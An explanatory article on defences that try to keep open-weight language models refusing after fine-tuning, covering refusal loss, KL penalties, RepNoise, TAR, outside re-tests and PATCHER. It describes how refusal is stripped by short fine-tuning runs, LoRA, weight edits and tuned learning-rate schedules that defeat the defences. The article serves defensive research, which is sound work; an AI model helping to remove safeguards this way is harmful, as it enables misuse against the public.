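# Defended checkpoints: anchoring losses and KL constraints against the removal of refusal by fine-tuning

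## Refusal, released weights and fine-tuning attacks

A defended checkpoint is a saved set of a language model's weights that its developer has trained further before release so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests after later tampering. Ordinary refusal usually does not survive such tampering. Anyone with a chat model's weights can train it further on examples they choose, and a very short run is often enough to stop it refusing. One family of defences combines a loss that ties refusal to a fixed target with a penalty on KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) that keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. The contribution of each part depends a good deal on who controls the later training.

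### How models learn refusal and lose it

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Base models rarely refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. The chat version, which had also gone through alignment training, gave practically none. Developers usually start alignment training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers, including refusals of harmful requests. They then apply a preference method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly.

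Supervised fine-tuning works by lowering the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next target token, after the prompt and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model gives the whole target a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02 nats; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.02 it is 3.91. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. The formula is the same whether the target is a refusal or a set of instructions for a burglary, so the procedure that installed the refusal also serves to remove it.

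A fine-tuning attack removes a model's refusals by training it further. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model answered 1.5% of harmful test requests before this training, 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

The researchers' explanation is that refusal depends on the first few words of a reply. The chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful test set. When the researchers forced the unaligned base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any safety training. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than an opening phrase. On the text of harmful answers, the aligned and base models' predictions differed most over the opening tokens and much less later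 on. Training on harmful answers acts most strongly on these same tokens, because the chat model gives the opening of a compliant answer a low probability, which produces the largest loss and gradients there.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the loss of alignment by the amount of data behind it. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data and derive that a small new dataset disturbs the fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Alignment data is tiny compared with pre-training data, so alignment weakens first and the model moves back towards its pre-training behaviour. They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more. The theorem relies on strong simplifications, including binary tokens, and is better read as describing a tendency than as predicting how any given model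 will behave. It is compatible with the first-few-words explanation.

In September 2025, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) described most safety training as still concentrated on the opening tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general ones. This is decent evidence of deep alignment, but the measurement involves no attack, and a deep change in behaviour could still be easy to reverse.

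Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a substantially lower refusal rate as a frequent result of adapting an aligned model to a specialist domain. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), users rarely deploy an aligned model without modifying it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 examples whose responses were all safe, many of them outright refusals of harmful requests. The model's compliance with dangerous biology requests still rose from 0% to 74%.

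### What an attacker needs

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of an attacker who deliberately removes refusal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. It expresses this goal with two quantities. Harmful loss is the model's average prediction loss on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them. Capability loss is the same average on tasks that measure general ability. A successful attack lowers harmful loss without raising capability loss. A defence can therefore succeed by keeping harmful loss high, which is the aim of anchoring refusal, or by making capability collapse along with refusal.

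A refusal-removal attack is any change to a model's weights made to remove refusal. The two main forms are further training and weight edits, which alter the weights directly without training. Training now takes little compute as well, largely because of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, together they hold about half a million, or about 3% of that number. Using LoRA and compressed weights, Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusal from a 405-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight GPUs.

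### Who controls the training

Suppose a developer trains a model with one loss term for refusal and another for closeness to the original model, then publishes the weights. Those terms shaped the weights, but they are absent from the loss that an attacker minimises when fine-tuning the model. The attacker also chooses the data, settings and number of steps. A KL penalty used before release therefore cannot limit how far the model drifts afterwards. The developer can only choose a starting point from which the attacker's training goes badly, and even good starting points tend to become less effective as training continues, as Zloczower and colleagues found for six defences. The developer also cannot monitor this training, because open-weight models run on users' own computers, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) noted in its coverage of stripped models.

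In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and the provider runs the training, usually without releasing the weights. The provider writes the loss, so it can add a KL penalty to the customer's objective and apply it at every step. It can also test the resulting model before anyone uses it. An attacker who comes in as a customer controls little besides the data. But unlike a developer who releases weights, the provider has customers who are paying for the model to change, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that would defeat the purpose of the service.

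Results from a fine-tuning service do not carry over to released weights. A penalty that preserves refusal in the service may work only while it is part of the training loss, and an attacker who has the weights would leave it out.

### Anchoring losses and KL divergence

An anchoring loss is a training term that ties a chosen behaviour or internal state to a fixed target. The simplest example is a refusal loss, which is the cross-entropy loss above with harmful prompts as $x$ and refusals as $y$. Zloczower and colleagues use "anchoring" more broadly, for any defence meant to prevent a model from learning harmful behaviour.

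*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that this signal is sparse because it raises the probability of the refusal tokens in the training set and ignores the rest of the aligned model's output distribution. The paper instead proposes training the model to match, on safety data, the full output distribution of a reference model, a frozen copy of the original aligned model.

Matching distributions calls for KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

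$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible next tokens, and the trainer averages the divergence over positions and prompts. A model's expected cross-entropy on a dataset equals the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, plus a constant that depends only on the data. Supervised fine-tuning therefore already minimises a KL divergence, as Ji and colleagues note. In practice, a refusal loss pulls the model towards written answers, while a KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model.

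KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of the two distributions affects what a penalty punishes. Take a single harmful prompt and allow only two outcomes, refusing and complying. The reference model refuses with probability 0.98, and after some training the changed model refuses with probability 0.5. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{reference} \,\|\, \text{changed}) = 0.98\ln\tfrac{0.98}{0.5} + 0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.5} \approx 0.60 \text{ nats}$$

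$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{changed} \,\|\, \text{reference}) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.98} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.02} \approx 1.27 \text{ nats}$$

Both lines compare the same two models, but the penalty doubles when the changed model comes first. In that direction, the sum gives most weight to what the changed model now does, and half the time it does something that the reference model almost never did. With a larger change, the ranking reverses. If the changed model refuses with probability 0.001, KL(reference || changed) is about 6.7 nats, while KL(changed || reference) is about 3.9 and in this example can never exceed 3.91, even if refusal is lost completely. A description of a recipe that mentions "a KL penalty" without giving the direction is therefore incomplete.

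### Why recipes pair a targeted loss with a global penalty

A KL penalty averaged over all kinds of prompts protects refusal only very weakly. Suppose that harmful prompts make up 1% of the prompts on which the trainer measures the penalty, that the probability of refusing them falls from 0.98 to 0.02, and that nothing else changes. The divergence on the harmful prompts is about 3.74 nats (in either direction, because the two probabilities sum to 1), but the average over all prompts is only about 0.04 nats. The average would be roughly the same if, on every prompt, one even choice between two words shifted from 50% to 63%, which hardly any user would notice. If the trainer measures the penalty on harmless prompts alone, the loss of refusal adds nothing to it.

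A refusal loss averaged over harmful prompts would jump from 0.02 to 3.91 nats in the same event. Its weakness is everywhere else. A model that refuses every request it receives, or that has forgotten how to write code, can still have an excellent refusal loss. So the usual design adds the two:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta;\ \text{harmful prompts}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{reference} \,\|\, \theta;\ \text{harmless prompts})$$

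Recipes differ in the direction of the KL term and the choice of prompts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much drift on ordinary prompts the trainer accepts in exchange for firmer refusal. Some methods for the service setting narrow the constraint. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps the model's confidence close to the reference model's only on safety-related tokens and leaves other tokens largely free. The reason given is that model-wide restrictions often harm performance on the user's task.

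The KL term limits the damage that the defender's own training does to the model. It no longer applies once the weights are released and an attacker fine-tunes them.

### Attack success, over-refusal and capability

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a judge, usually another language model. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Dombrowski and colleagues used the StrongREJECT evaluator on their own questions about biology, chemistry and cyber attacks, and report the result as compliance. Rates from different judges and prompts cannot be safely compared. The rate is also not always near zero before a model is modified. For example, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), unmodified open-weight models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests.

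A defender can achieve a low attack success rate by making the model refuse so readily that it also refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to cues in the training prompts that the model learns to associate with refusing. Some of those cues are harmless, and the model then refuses harmless requests that contain them. It might, for example, refuse to explain how to kill a stuck process on a computer.

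Capability scores come from ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, and the choice of test matters. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusal by fine-tuning, multiple-choice accuracy barely moved, but the quality of the Llama models' answers to open-ended trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, damage that a multiple-choice test alone would have missed. A defended checkpoint needs scores from both before and after an attack. The over-refusal and capability scores from before the attack show how much the defence itself reduces the model's usefulness. An attack success rate means little without a capability score measured after the same attack.

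### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues used measures of this kind to estimate how much dangerous help refusal prevents. They multiplied a model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyber attacks, by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The product is a rough proxy for the dangerous help a model will give. The safety gap is the difference in that product between the intact model and the same model with its safeguards stripped. The figures below are for biology in the Llama-3 family, after fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The products and gaps are calculated from the study's published accuracy and compliance rates.

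| Parameters | Accuracy, stripped | Compliance, intact → stripped | Accuracy × compliance, intact → stripped | Safety gap | Trivia answer quality, intact → stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.80 → 0.58 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.93 → 0.70 |
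| 70 billion (Llama-3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.97 → 0.84 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.97 → 0.92 |

The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. The 70-billion-parameter model is an exception to the trend because it already answered 18% of the requests before the attack. The largest model also lost the least quality, so it offers an attacker the best trade-off of the models in the table.

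In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, the other family tested, the growth with scale is partly an artefact, because the small models rarely refused even before fine-tuning. The intact 0.5-billion-parameter version complied with 74% of the biology requests, and fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered that to 51%. From 7 billion parameters up the pattern is clear enough, with compliance rising from 43% to 98% at 7 billion and from 21% to 92% at 72 billion. The evidence covers only two families, and a model that picks the right option on a test may still write poor instructions, in which case the product overstates the danger. None of these models had any protection against tampering, so the results show the problem that a defended checkpoint has to solve.

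Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones of similar ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

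Stripped models are easy to find. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a large public host for model weights, held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", labels that advertise missing safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A version of GLM-5.3 whose maker claims that it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests was still available in November. A tag count relies on uploaders' own labels and may not separate originals from copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) instead used a language model to classify repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies. The copies are in other people's accounts, so they remain there when an original is removed.

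Production is also speeding up. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, by which time a tool named Heretic had reduced the weight edit to a single command. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026, so a defence against fine-tuning alone would not stop the most common method.

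## Two early defended checkpoints, RepNoise and TAR

In 2024 two research groups published RepNoise and TAR, methods that they said let a large language model keep its safeguards after an attacker fine-tuned the released weights. Henderson and colleagues had tried something similar a year earlier on smaller BERT-style models (an older kind that fills in missing words), but RepNoise and TAR were among the first attempts on chat models with billions of parameters. Outside researchers have since broken both defences with changes as small as reshuffling the attacker's training data, and TAR's developers now claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, down from thousands.

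### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise, short for representation noising, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They wanted to remove harmful information from the model, so that an attacker would have to teach it again and could not simply switch off a refusal. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give the loss as follows. (Qi also led the earlier work on the first few tokens of a refusal.)

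$$L_{\text{RepNoise}}(\theta) = L(\theta;\ D_{\text{retain}}) \;-\; \alpha\, L(\theta;\ D_{\text{harm}}) \;+\; \beta\, L_{\text{noise}}(\theta)$$

$$L_{\text{noise}}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_\theta(x)\mid x)\ \|\ \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \quad x \in D_{\text{harm}}$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on ordinary data, which keeps the model useful. The second is the same loss on harmful questions and answers with its sign reversed, so training makes those answers less probable. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this term can grow until it ruins the model unless $\alpha$ limits its influence. Training can also satisfy this term easily by changing only the model's last layers, and an attacker could reverse that change just as easily.

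The noise term acts on every layer. Here $z_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is standard Gaussian noise. For a single normally distributed activation with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is 2 nats when the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, and it is zero only when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. If the term reaches zero, the activations on harmful text look like noise and carry little information about the text.

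RepNoise thus uses KL divergence to pull harmful activations towards noise, whereas a KL penalty keeps outputs close to those of a reference model. The RepNoise loss includes no reference model, so preserving ordinary behaviour depends entirely on the first term.

Rosati and colleagues reported that the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They limited the claim to attackers who fine-tune, and they acknowledged that fine-tuning with a high enough learning rate (the size of each training step) overcomes the defense.

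### TAR: training against a simulated attack

The starting point of TAR, or Tampering Attack Resistance, is that a defender can run the attack first. During defence training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, looks at the damage, and adjusts the original so that the next attack goes worse. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that safeguards trained this way on Llama-3-8B-Instruct withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The objective is

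$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Before the first round, the developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering.
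2. In each round, a simulated attacker copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
3. At several points along those 64 steps, the trainer measures the tamper-resistance loss of the attacked copy on data that the simulated attacker has not seen.
4. The trainer computes the gradient of that loss at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.
5. The trainer adds the gradient of the retain loss, measured on the original weights, takes one step, and discards the attacked copy.

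Step 4 relies on an approximation. An attack moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ depends on $\theta$. TAR treats $\delta$ as a constant because tracing that dependence back through 64 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model would take far too much computation.

A model with one weight shows what the approximation leaves out. Let the attacker's loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Each attack step then multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta a$. With $\eta a = 0.01$, a defender who shifts the starting weight by 1 shifts the attacked weight by 0.53 after 64 steps and by 0.007 after 500. TAR's approximation sets both shifts to 1. The example overstates how quickly the starting point's effect fades in real models, which have many directions in which the attacker's loss hardly curves and the effect lasts much longer. It still shows that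 long attacks are hard to resist because the attacker's training gradually erases the effect of the defender's starting point.

The retain loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Both parts use only ordinary text. The first, $L_{\text{LM}}$, is cross-entropy. The second is the squared distance between the model's hidden states $h_\theta$ (its activations between layers) and those of $\theta_0$, the model before this training began. This second part is an anchoring loss on internal states, which TAR uses where other recipes use a KL penalty on outputs.

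### Restricting knowledge and keeping refusal

TAR has versions with different aims, and it is known mainly for those that restrict knowledge. These are meant to make the model fail at questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyber attacks, whether or not it would refuse them. The initial safeguard pushes activations on such material towards fixed random vectors, much as RepNoise does. The tamper-resistance loss then rewards high entropy in the attacked copy's predictions, which means spreading them as evenly as possible over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary.

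In the ICLR version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) explain why they preferred an entropy loss to the more obvious choice of raising the attacker's own loss. When they tried raising the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Under the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of its 64 steps.

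The refusal version needs a different loss, because a model that refuses should write a coherent refusal and not random tokens. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares two answers to the same prompt:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(b\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

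Here $\theta'$ are the attacked weights, $y_r$ is a refusal, $y_h$ is a harmful answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is higher under the attacked weights than under the reference model. The loss can therefore be low even when the refusal is improbable, and it improves when both answers become less likely if the refusal's probability falls by a smaller factor.

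To test knowledge restriction, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other models. Attacks ran for 500 steps by default. They varied in data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and in whether the attacker trained all the weights or used LoRA. In the table below, general accuracy is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, excluding those related to the restricted subject. Hazardous accuracy is accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

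| Restricted subject | General accuracy, original → TAR | Hazardous accuracy, original | Hazardous accuracy, TAR before attack | Hazardous accuracy, TAR after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The best earlier method let biosecurity accuracy return to an average of 61.3%, so the gain looks large. However, the defense lowers general accuracy by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Biosecurity accuracy also varied widely between attacks. Most attacks left it close to chance, but six of the 26 raised it above 50%, and one of the two LoRA attacks raised it to 68%, almost the level of the undefended model. An attacker needs only one method that works, and LoRA takes little compute.

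Where the defence held, general accuracy after the attack was also low, and the model had largely stopped working. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but they point out that an honest user's model would degrade in the same way if the training data happened to include restricted material. By contrast, fine-tuning on economics text raised accuracy in that subject from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changed biosecurity accuracy.

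The refusal version did much worse. The next table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, before and after five fine-tuning attacks. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10. The other defences are R2D2, which trains a model against adversarial prompts, and Representation Rerouting, which turns activations on harmful text away from their original direction.

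| Model | MT-Bench before attack | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| R2D2 (on Zephyr-7B) | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |
| RepNoise (on Llama-2-7B) | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR lowers the success rate after an attack by 8.6 points compared with ordinary refusal training, but it also lowers the MT-Bench score by 1.8 points and more than doubles the success rate before any fine-tuning. The defended model is therefore easier to misuse without changing its weights. R2D2 and RepNoise start from other models, so their rows are a rougher comparison.

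The result is weaker than the training record suggests. By the end of defence training, the model still preferred refusals to harmful answers in almost every comparison after a simulated attack. But the real attacks used different data and ran for roughly 170 to 340 steps (estimated from the dataset and batch sizes), compared with 64 in the simulation. The DPO loss also measures a preference between two given texts, whereas the attack success rate depends on what the model writes. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result, and the experiments do not separate them.

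### What each part of TAR adds

Both versions of the TAR study include ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, all on the biosecurity model. The researchers corrected errors in their data and code between the two versions, which makes it important to compare them.

| Variant | General accuracy, 2024 | Hazardous accuracy after attack, 2024 | General accuracy, 2025 | Hazardous accuracy after attack, 2025 |
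|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAR | 54.9% | 31.3% | 54.7% | 35.2% |
| Without simulated attacks | 59.7% | 59.4% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Without the initial safeguard | 62.5% | 46.9% | 62.5% | 35.5% |
| Without the hidden-state part of the retain loss | 49.6% | 38.7% | not reported | not reported |

Most of the defence's durability comes from the simulated attacks. Without them, hazardous accuracy after an attack is about 26 points higher in the corrected results, similar to the level with earlier defences. The initial safeguard seemed to add 15.6 points of durability in the 2024 results, but only 0.3 points in the 2025 results. It does lower hazardous accuracy before an attack, from 47.3% to 28.1%.

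In 2024, the hidden-state part of the retain loss appeared to add 5.3 points of general accuracy, as intended, and, more surprisingly, 7.4 points of durability. Preserving ordinary behaviour may let training act more strongly against the harmful material without ruining the model. However, the durability figure comes from the uncorrected experiments, and the initial safeguard's apparent benefit in the same table almost vanished after the corrections. The accuracy gain is plausible, but the durability gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

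The two losses can also be reweighted to trade general capability for robustness. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 and kept the retain weight fixed, hazardous accuracy after attack fell 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, and general accuracy fell 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

The choice of simulated attackers had a larger effect than this weighting. Early versions failed against an attacker who combined ordinary and harmful training in sequence. Adding a 64-step imitation of that attacker to the simulation cut hazardous accuracy after the full attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. The developers could patch this weakness because they had found it, but they could not do the same for an attack nobody had thought to simulate.

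### The re-test

Qi and colleagues reran the original attacks on the checkpoints that both groups had released, at first with the original code. They stayed within each defence's assumptions, using only fine-tuning attacks with a modest budget. They tested only the knowledge-restricting version of TAR because they judged TAR's reported effect on refusal to be marginal.

The first change was the order of the training examples. RepNoise's evaluation code never shuffled them, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples. The published results fell within the range they saw. But at two of the three learning rates in the original study, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended Llama model. For TAR, they repeated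 three attacks for 1,000 steps. The 2024 study had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Over five seeds, the most successful run of each attack passed 60%, not far below the original model's level of about 70%. Because an attacker can try again, the most successful run is a better guide to security than a typical one.

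The training code also affected the results. The RepNoise attack code computed its loss on the prompt and on padding (filler tokens that make all examples equally long) as well as on the answer, which weakened the attack. When Qi and colleagues used a standard Hugging Face trainer and computed the loss only on the answer, the attacks consistently left RepNoise no safer than the undefended model. TAR also did worse against the standard trainer. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack it.

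At least part of TAR's resistance was numerical instability at the start of training, which practitioners routinely tune away for reasons unrelated to attacks. In the attacks that TAR resisted, gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the loss spiked. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps moved the weights so far that they broke the model. They therefore used a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, and let the rate decline afterwards. With the same amount of computation, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack recovered most of the biosecurity accuracy on every run.

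Other results challenge the idea that either method removes knowledge. The first released TAR checkpoint scored about 25% on the biosecurity test in its standard format, which counts whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. When researchers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and extracted the answers from its replies, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning TAR on text from its own retain set, which should contain nothing the model was meant to lose, also restored much of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. A model cannot relearn missing information from 100 unrelated examples, so the information must have remained in a form that further training could reach.

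The side effects were also worse than the original tests had shown. The corrected TAR checkpoint lost about 11 points on MMLU, in line with the TAR paper's figures, but this multiple-choice score didn't reflect most of the damage, as with the stripped Llama models. On tasks where the model has to write out an answer, it often produced nonsense. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the share of programming problems solved fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model also frequently gave garbled replies to elementary biology questions such as "What is microbiology?"

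The side effect most relevant to refusal is that the restricted model complied with more harmful requests in general. Its compliance rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on one set of 330 harmful instructions, and from 22.2% to 32.2% on another set. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training undid some of the model's earlier refusal training. TAR's retain data was ordinary biology text and general instructions, so the retain loss probably did little to preserve refusal.

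### The reply from TAR's authors

Tamirisa and colleagues responded to some of these findings, and accepted several, in an appendix to the 2025 version of the TAR study. They attributed the model's weakness to changes in prompt format to their retain data, which contained much of the hazardous material the model was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the new checkpoint no longer had this weakness, although it handled harmless biology questions much worse than the first.

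The seed problem arose because a software library had silently replaced the researchers' seeds with a default. As a result, the attacks in the 2024 tests presented data in orders already used during defence training. After the correction, Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same variation at 1,000 steps that their critics had reported. They maintain that the defence holds up across seeds for 500 steps, almost eight times the length of the simulated attacks. The published version claims no more than that, reducing the earlier figures from thousands of steps to hundreds and from 28 attacks to 26.

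The reply largely fails to address the learning-rate schedule. None of the 26 attacks uses the longer warm-up that had worked so reliably. Two use a schedule that repeatedly lowers the rate and resets it, and these recovered 53% and 52% accuracy within 500 steps. So even on the narrower claim, the outcome depends on settings that the attacker chooses. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence covers, much as a safe's rating specifies the tools and the number of minutes it withstands, and report the worst result within those limits. By that standard, TAR's biosecurity figure would be 68% rather than 35.2%.

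### Longer simulated attacks

If TAR's protection fades because real attacks outlast its simulated ones, an obvious remedy is to simulate longer attacks. The obstacle is cost. TAR runs a new 64-step attack for every update to the defended model, or 48,000 attack steps for 750 updates. In June 2026, researchers mainly at Tsinghua University proposed a way round this in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Their method, PATCHER, runs one long simulated attack, records the total change in the weights as an attack vector $\delta$, and reuses that vector for many defence steps. The defender minimises

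$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{CE}}(\theta + \delta;\ D_{\text{safe}}) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}}(\theta;\ D_{\text{safe}})$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $D_{\text{safe}}$ pairs harmful prompts with safe responses. This is a refusal loss applied twice, once to the weights that the developer will release and once to the same weights after the simulated attack. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, each simulated attack lasts 300 steps, and each vector serves for 1,000 defence steps before the next attack. Fifteen such cycles require 4,500 attack steps in total. A fresh 300-step attack at each of the 15,000 defence steps would have required 4.5 million. PATCHER has no separate retain loss and no KL penalty.

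The paper also derives how the length of the simulation affects the defender's gradient. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error of the gradient that the defender uses, compared with the exact gradient for an attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. Then, for a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

$T_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the simulated attack, $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their gradients. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second part, which vanishes when the simulated and real attacks are equally long. The first part comes from treating the attack as a constant displacement, as in the one-weight example, and it grows with the length of the real attack regardless of how long the simulation runs. Reusing the vector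 adds only a term in $\eta^2$. The derivation assumes that the attacker trains on the same data as the simulation, and a bound on the gradient's error does not guarantee safety.

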